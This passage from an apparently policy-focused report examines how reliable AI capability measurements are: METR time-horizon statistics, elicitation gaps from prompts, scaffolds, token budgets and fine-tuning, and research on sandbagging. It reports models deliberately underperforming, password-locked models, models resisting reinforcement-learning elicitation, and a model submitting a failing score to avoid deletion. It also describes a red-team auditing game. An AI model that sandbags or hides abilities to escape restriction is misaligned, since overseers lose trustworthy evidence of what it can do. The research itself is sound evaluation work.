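To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate that point. Some of the bootstrap's redrawn samples leave out those failures, which puts the estimated 50% point past 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. The upper limit therefore moves away from the main estimate faster than the lower limit does.

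METR originally had few long tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks were in the length range that mattered at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. It also argues that a company could get those successes by training on similar cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which companies have other reasons to do.

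The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than the other two, but this doesn't mean METR measured it better. The part from 30 to 55 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

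METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR reported that it could not find an upper bound with these tasks, and that finding one from testing alone would require more hard tasks.

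METR still gave the opinion that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research and development "fully and reliably" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. It also had background information on trends and a little evidence from Anthropic. These are sensible grounds for an opinion, but none gives a number to compare with a threshold.

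### Opus 4.6 against a threshold of 8 hours

Suppose a policy sets a threshold at a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is well past that, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but the interval starts at 5.3 hours, so chance in which tasks were selected could account for the whole excess. In March 2026 METR also tested how much the estimate depended on its modelling choices, and several of the reasonable alternatives put the model below 8 hours.

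The analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's program, which had penalized steep slopes (a common technique called regularization) and so made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A model that METR had placed at 9.5 hours could have dropped to 7.6, below the invented threshold, without any new tests.

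Even without the penalty, the logistic curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR showed the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improvement lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. If the threshold were 10 hours, a developer could move a model from above it to below it by fixing the model's errors on short tasks.

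METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, and the reasonable ones gave time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. It compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, barely past the threshold.

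Errors in the human times are harder to fix. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, so the strongest models get credit for tasks that are shorter than recorded. As a simple check, METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

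METR also used SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR warns against relying on this figure, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

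The biggest change came from leaving out the 34 of 228 tasks that METR has published, which a model might have seen in training. This moves the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Past 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| All tasks, long ones capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h | Yes |
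| All tasks, one slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | Barely |
| All tasks, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min | No |

The private-only figure guards against leaked answers, but METR found no sign of a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no memorized material. Nearly all of the difference between the two figures came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them in between 0 and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed the same four in 86 to 100%. The tasks involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 is good at optimization elsewhere too. If METR is right that the successes are real, dropping the public tasks removes some of the model's strengths from the test. The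 invented policy would have to state which tasks count, because a regulator could not work that out from the word "horizon".

The nearly 5-hour gap between the two horizon estimates also makes the difference in performance look larger than it is. At the slopes that METR's figures imply, the fitted chance of success on an 8-hour task is about 56% with all the tasks and about 48% with only the private ones.

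Most of METR's alternatives lowered the horizon, but correcting at least one omission would raise it. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If a skilled person works on a task for six hours and fails, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves it out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Applying that increase on top of the SIMEX adjustment would bring Opus 4.6 back up to between 10 and 11 hours. Multiplying the two corrections is crude, since they may overlap, but it would be a mistake to read the table as a series of steps toward the true value.

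METR thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, and most of the alternative results fall within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On this evidence, Opus 4.6 more likely than not has a horizon above 8 hours on METR's full set of tasks, but nobody could establish this with 95% confidence.

### Longer tasks and other evidence

METR could address saturation by writing harder tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. It typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a 100-hour task would take about 400 hours of skilled work and might not produce a single success. METR could use expert estimates instead, but these are noisier than measured times and would add that noise at the end of the scale where the strongest models are.

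In the meantime, METR relied more on information from developers. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few evaluations itself, over ten working days. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. It based this on a competition-style AI research task and, again, on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. METR discloses at the top of both summaries that Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text.

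Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's update of the time horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

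Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially in the updated results, but judgment lagged behind coding. A model would presumably need both to cross a threshold for automating AI research. A single horizon in hours, measured on tasks that a program can score, could therefore put a model past that threshold when it still could not design a useful experiment. The type of task can matter even more. Kwa reports that when METR applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

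### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, tested this in October 2026 on the results of 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, and then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty rises with human time. This approach comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together.

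The relation was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A threshold written as a multiple ("ten times the horizon of the previous model") would be easier or harder to meet depending on the previous model's horizon.

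On all 12 accuracy measures they tried, their two statistical models beat the shared-slope version of METR's curve at predicting results for task families left out of the fitting. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis doesn't change Opus 4.6's estimated horizon much.

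Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current range. If it has another flat stretch between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a slightly improved model could jump from one end of that stretch to the other, and testers who assume a straight line would not notice. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time before interpreting a new horizon. They also found that METR's horizons track their own direct estimates of model ability almost perfectly once both are on the same scale, so the ranking of models may be sound even where the conversion into minutes is not.

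### A steady trend through uncertain points

None of these reanalyses overturned METR's main finding that horizons have grown exponentially. METR originally estimated a doubling time of six to seven months, and fits to more recent data give about four. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain. If all the human times were off by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

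A trend can be this much firmer than the points on it because many errors leave the slope alone. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. Errors that differ from model to model tend to cancel. With n models, the standard error of the slope is

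$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}\; s_D}$$

where s is the typical error in one model's horizon, counted in doublings, and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the release dates. Imagine 20 models released at even intervals over five years, each with a 95% interval of a factor of two either way, so that s is about half a doubling. If the true doubling time is six months, the line gives it a 95% interval of roughly 5.6 to 6.5 months. No single model's horizon is known to better than a factor of two.

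Errors that grow with task length matter more, because the estimates for newer models depend on the longer tasks. Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. A bias that grew from nothing at the short end to a factor of two at the long end would add only one doubling and change the overall doubling time by 7 or 8%. It could distort the most recent part of the trend more, and most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias of this sort that the public data can't test. Those people's times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are, so growth would be faster than it appears.

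Some support comes from METR (2026), which recalculated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026 and found that the new values generally fell inside the old intervals. But the two sets share 155 tasks, so this was not an independent replication.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four growth models to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but they produced very different forecasts. Even good measurements of past horizons therefore don't settle how horizons will grow, and anyone who forecasts them, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra has done, must choose among the models on other grounds.

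If time horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in all of them would move the date when the trend passes 8 hours by about five months. A government deciding when to have its rules ready could plan around an error of that size. But the invented policy depends on whether one named model has passed 8 hours, and for Opus 4.6 the answer changes when METR leaves out 34 tasks.

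## The elicitation gap: what a model can do with more effort

The reanalyses of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon all used attempts METR had already recorded. A team with a better scaffold or a larger computing budget might have turned some of the failures into passes. Nobody can tell from the test result how large this elicitation gap is.

Unless cheating or luck inflated it, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more effort. Extra effort sometimes makes results worse, but testers can always go back to the earlier method, so the best result obtained so far cannot fall.

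*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of how large the gap might be. Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen techniques for improving a finished model and calculated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each, meaning the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique did. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though a few made the model 100 times more expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one kind of task didn't mean that the model had improved generally.

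### Prompts and scaffolds

Prompting is the easiest way to get more out of a model, because it changes only the text the model receives. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at more than ninefold on many tests. Today's reasoning models work through problems step by step without a prompt to do so, which may be why Ku's coaching prompts hardly changed GPT-5's scores.

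Prompting can still greatly change the score of a model that has been told to underperform. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, told open models to underperform on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen3-32B scored about 27%. Adding five correctly answered examples to the prompt raised its score to 73%. The same method lowered Mistral-24B's score from about 24% to 16%, so a tester can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

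A scaffold can add abilities that no prompt would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error). With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

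Gaps that large may be rarer now. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolds because developers would train them directly for long tasks, but they called this prediction very uncertain.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The limit keeps tests affordable, and until late 2025 it seldom mattered much, because models tended to get stuck well before reaching it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, reports that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

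The gain from more compute depends heavily on the test. In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets on five tests and let them submit an unlimited number of answers.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
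| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Scores on the two coding tests rose little, partly because their usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, however, even a budget about 600 times larger barely changed the scores. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

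AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model's time horizon depends on those tasks. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If a policy set its threshold at 8 hours on this measure, those models would cross it only with the higher limit.

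The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget. A tester who uses the same budget every year may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than those of the model before it.

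On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points, so testers can't simply stop where scores level off. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and if the pattern continued, the model would pass 50% at around 660 million tokens. If a threshold were set at 50% with no stated budget, it would be unclear whether this model had crossed it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even where scores do level off, another scaffold might have kept them rising.

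### Repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p at 10% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the threshold is 50%, the model is far below it with one attempt and well above it with ten. It crosses the threshold at the seventh attempt, when its chance of at least one success rises from 47% to 52%.

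Testers have allowed models very different numbers of attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the numbers used in published cybersecurity tests. The British and American AI institutes allowed 10 when they tested OpenAI's o1, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 65%, 72% and 96% under these three limits.

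Those figures assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If a model instead always passed one task in ten and always failed the rest, it would also average 10%, but it would still be at 10% after ten attempts. Real models are somewhere in between. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on coding tasks, from which the formula would predict 88% with five attempts, but the model reached 52.9%. Testers should therefore run the extra attempts instead of calculating their effect from an average score.

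For a task that a model has attempted n times with c successes, Wei and colleagues use a standard estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% rate into the simpler formula gives 65% again, but estimates made this way are too low on average, because bad luck in the 20 runs lowers them more than equally good luck raises them.

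#### When extra attempts are a fair measure

Counting the best of ten attempts makes sense if the person using the model could also make ten attempts and recognize the one that worked. Wei and colleagues argue that much of cybersecurity meets both conditions. An attacker who breaks into a system knows it at once, and someone analysing a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like. But someone guessing passwords on a live website may find the account locked after a few tries, so Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt for attacks of that kind.

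Ten attempts are much less useful to someone who can't tell which succeeded. A novice with ten different protocols for growing a virus might need weeks of laboratory work to test each one. On Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are similarly hard to check, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the lower figure is inflated, because the scoring gave credit if any submission was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

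Someone who can't check a model's answers can ask for many and take the most common one. OpenAI tried this with its model gpt-oss on two biology tests, and it didn't improve the results. So a test of biological knowledge that credits the best of ten answers probably overstates what a novice would get from the model. A hacking test that allows only one attempt probably understates what an attacker would get.

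Splitting a fixed token budget among several attempts can raise or lower a model's score. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total number of tokens among ten shorter attempts, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrow set of tasks. It can remove refusals, bring out an ability that prompting doesn't, or teach the model a new one. Attackers can also fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

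Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an adversary could make the model with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reduce refusals to nearly zero. Then they trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

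The original model scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Overall, the fine-tuned models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

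This is much better evidence than a low score from the original model would have been, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a better training method than OpenAI had in 2025.

### Whether any amount of effort can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. No one has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of a model's abilities. More training, a different scaffold or a method nobody has thought of might let a model succeed at a task it had failed. A model might also have some of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest while doing it.

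*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, divides the problem into two cases. In one, the worry is that a human will misuse the model, so testers only need to have at least as much skill and labor as that person. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. The comparison holds only while the model and the tools around it stay fixed, since no developer can match the entire machine learning research community in improving them.

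When the worry is that the model itself may perform better in use than in a test, Redwood Research thinks fine-tuning can give a bound if several assumptions hold:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks. This can fail when there are few tasks. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five, while the model holds back on only one of the test tasks. A model might also notice that a human wrote the demonstrations it is learning from, and hold back only when it is producing its own text.
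- Underperformance costs the model marks in training. This requires people who can recognize better work or demonstrate it. They may be unable to if the model is better than they are, or if its best approach is one that no human would use. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as people do.
- Training removes behavior that costs marks. It may fail to if there are too few examples, or if the model holds back so rarely that training hardly notices. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so a model could protect itself by never trying its best strategies.

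The last of these possibilities now has some experimental support. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models to underperform, and the models resisted attempts to draw out their abilities through reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can in principle assess misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and the developer keeps the model from being stolen. But they think it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 fell short. Redwood Research claims a bound only for a named adversary under fixed conditions. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss comes close to what Redwood Research describes for human misusers, but the conditions did not stay fixed after release, because anyone can keep working on an open-weight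 model.

Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Redwood Research about a model that might act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart say fine-tuning stops working for superhuman abilities, because nobody can train a model on examples that don't exist. Redwood Research sees the same danger but treats it as an assumption to check in each case. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

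To test whether a method recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training each to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

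Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords.

But the demonstrations had to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its performance with the password, however many answers they used. They point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to mark answers, but its success depended on how well the locked model did at the start. On mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model, it rarely found a right answer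 for the training to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, whose lock disrupts the model's internal signals at every step. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, could not.

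Le and colleagues overturned part of that result. Earlier attempts had pushed an internal signal in the right direction, but the hidden performance returned only when the signal passed a certain level. Setting the signal directly to the value it has when the model answers honestly recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models, but failed on the circuit-broken ones. The method needs some examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. A tester who suspects a real model of hiding something would have no password and would need to find examples another way.

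In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on models from *The Elicitation Game*, and the best one depended on the lock:

| Locked Mistral model | Accuracy with five examples in the prompt | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 58.4% |
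| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1% | 29.4% |

The fine-tuning figures are averages of five trials, with a spread of 17 points either way in the first row. Fine-tuning may have done badly on the password-locked models because it used few demonstrations, which would fit the earlier finding that MMLU needs hundreds. Whatever the reason, a developer relying on fine-tuning alone would have missed about half of what a simple prompt recovered from the first model. Testers should try several methods and keep the best result.

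These experiments support Redwood Research's view for abilities that people can demonstrate or mark. They can't refute Barnett and Thiergart on superhuman abilities, because researchers can hide an ability and then look for it only if they know how to measure it. Redwood Research acknowledges this limit. It also cautions that a model that learned by itself to hold back might do so differently from one that researchers trained to hold back. Greenblatt and colleagues found a small sign that the origin of a lock matters. Toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

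### How much effort is enough

Since testers can't try everything, a policy has to specify how much effort they must make. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers match what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. A stricter rule would assume a well-funded adversary, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A policy could also ignore adversaries and require the best method known on a stated date.

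The invented model from earlier, which passed 23 of 50 tasks against a threshold of 50%, shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that extra effort would have these effects, and leave chance aside:

| Effort that counts | Tasks passed | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lone misuser with public tools, one attempt | 23 of 50 (46%) | No |
| Lone misuser with public tools, three attempts | 28 of 50 (56%) | Yes |
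| Well-funded group that fine-tunes the model | 29 of 50 (58%) | Yes |
| Best public method at release, one attempt | 24 of 50 (48%) | No |
| Best public method eight months later, one attempt | 31 of 50 (62%) | Yes |

Every row describes the same model, and none of the answers is wrong. A developer's forecast of a 20% chance of crossing the threshold would refer to a different event in each of the five rows.

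The realistic-misuser standard is closest to the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent, but it requires guessing what misusers can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that the abilities of state attackers are classified. A misuser's budget is also a poor guide to their abilities. Almost anyone can afford a run with a 50-million-token limit, which costs about $10 on average. Wei and colleagues used eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, and no outside help, to raise an older open model's score on one set of hacking exercises by more than 40% of its starting value. Specialist knowledge is scarcer. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

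Requiring tests to use the best known elicitation method avoids guesses about attackers, and outsiders can more easily check whether the requirement was met. But it may count methods that no likely attacker would use, and it must specify a date because the best known method changes over time. For a threshold on automating AI research, the most relevant user is the developer, which will presumably apply every method it has. It would make little sense to test the model with less effort than the developer's own engineers routinely use.

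Whatever the standard, the answer can change after release, as in the table's last row. Falling prices can have the same effect as better scaffolds, because more people can then afford larger budgets. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, which works if the developer still controls the model and can restrict it. Once the weights are public, a new test can still show that the model has crossed a threshold, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

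The Frontier Model Forum and Davidson and colleagues both suggest a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures below the level considered dangerous. AISI's results give an idea of how large the buffer might have to be. The larger token limit multiplied the cybersecurity time horizon by about seven, so a developer that tested only with the smaller limit would have to act when it measured a horizon of a little over one hour to guard against an 8-hour threshold. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at the smaller limit was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the buffer would bring the measures forward by about 13 months, and it would still cover only the effect of a larger token limit.

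## Sandbagging and test awareness: when a model may hold back

The invented model failed 27 of its 50 tasks, and it may have failed some of them on purpose. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and it is the term U in the formula for a score. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues use the word whether the model or its developer deliberately causes the underperformance. A developer could have a motive because a high score can lead to restrictions on releasing the model.

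A model may also fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses (which testers can usually see in the transcript), or because the testers' elicitation was weak. Sandbagging and weak elicitation are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the score rises when testers find a better way to elicit the model's abilities.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions neatly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse might remove the open refusals but leave subtly worse answers. Similarly, an attempt to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it. Nobody would have intended the low score, but it would be just as misleading as a deliberate one.

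### Underperformance with and without instructions

It is easy to make a model sandbag. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts or fine-tuning made models do badly on chosen tests while their general performance held up. Sandbagging seems harder on some tasks, though. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform on coding tasks, but then produced correct code.

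There is much less evidence that models underperform without being told to. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but first had it read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved about two thirds of the problems, and its written reasoning for a wrong answer mentioned staying below the limit. But Mahran (2026) notes in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that the model returned to full performance when the experimenters removed a phrase about monitoring from its instructions.

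Tice and colleagues adapted this set-up from an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, describes another model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

In each of these cases the model had learned that a high score would cost it something. That is enough to take the possibility seriously, but it gives no idea how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary capability test, where nobody leaves such a note. (A model may of course have read about capability thresholds in its training data.)

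### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people could identify which models were sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to each honest one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

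Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much smaller Llama model, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag but had unusual traits. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing.

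In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few examples of correct work.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, phase one | Blue team's probability, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
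| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while flipping a coin would have got two or three right. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because it put 92% on sandbagging in a test of general reasoning, where the model was not sandbagging, and 75% on the hacking exercises, where it was. The team also wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worst sandbagger. Some of the high probabilities may have been tactical, since the rules rewarded extreme ones.

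Reading transcripts didn't help because Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weak model, while the honest models had quirks that looked suspicious. An AI agent reviewing Baobab's science answers thought the model's 49.9% accuracy might be an attempt to look unremarkable. The blue team expected all five models to beat the small Llama model it had for comparison, so it suspected Yew when Yew failed in the same ways as Llama. Prompts didn't help either, because they raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

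Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, did better. They flagged Cedar on many of the tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Niyigaba and colleagues cite later work in which the probes' performance varied from model to model and was poor on kinds of deception they had not been trained on.

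#### What training recovered

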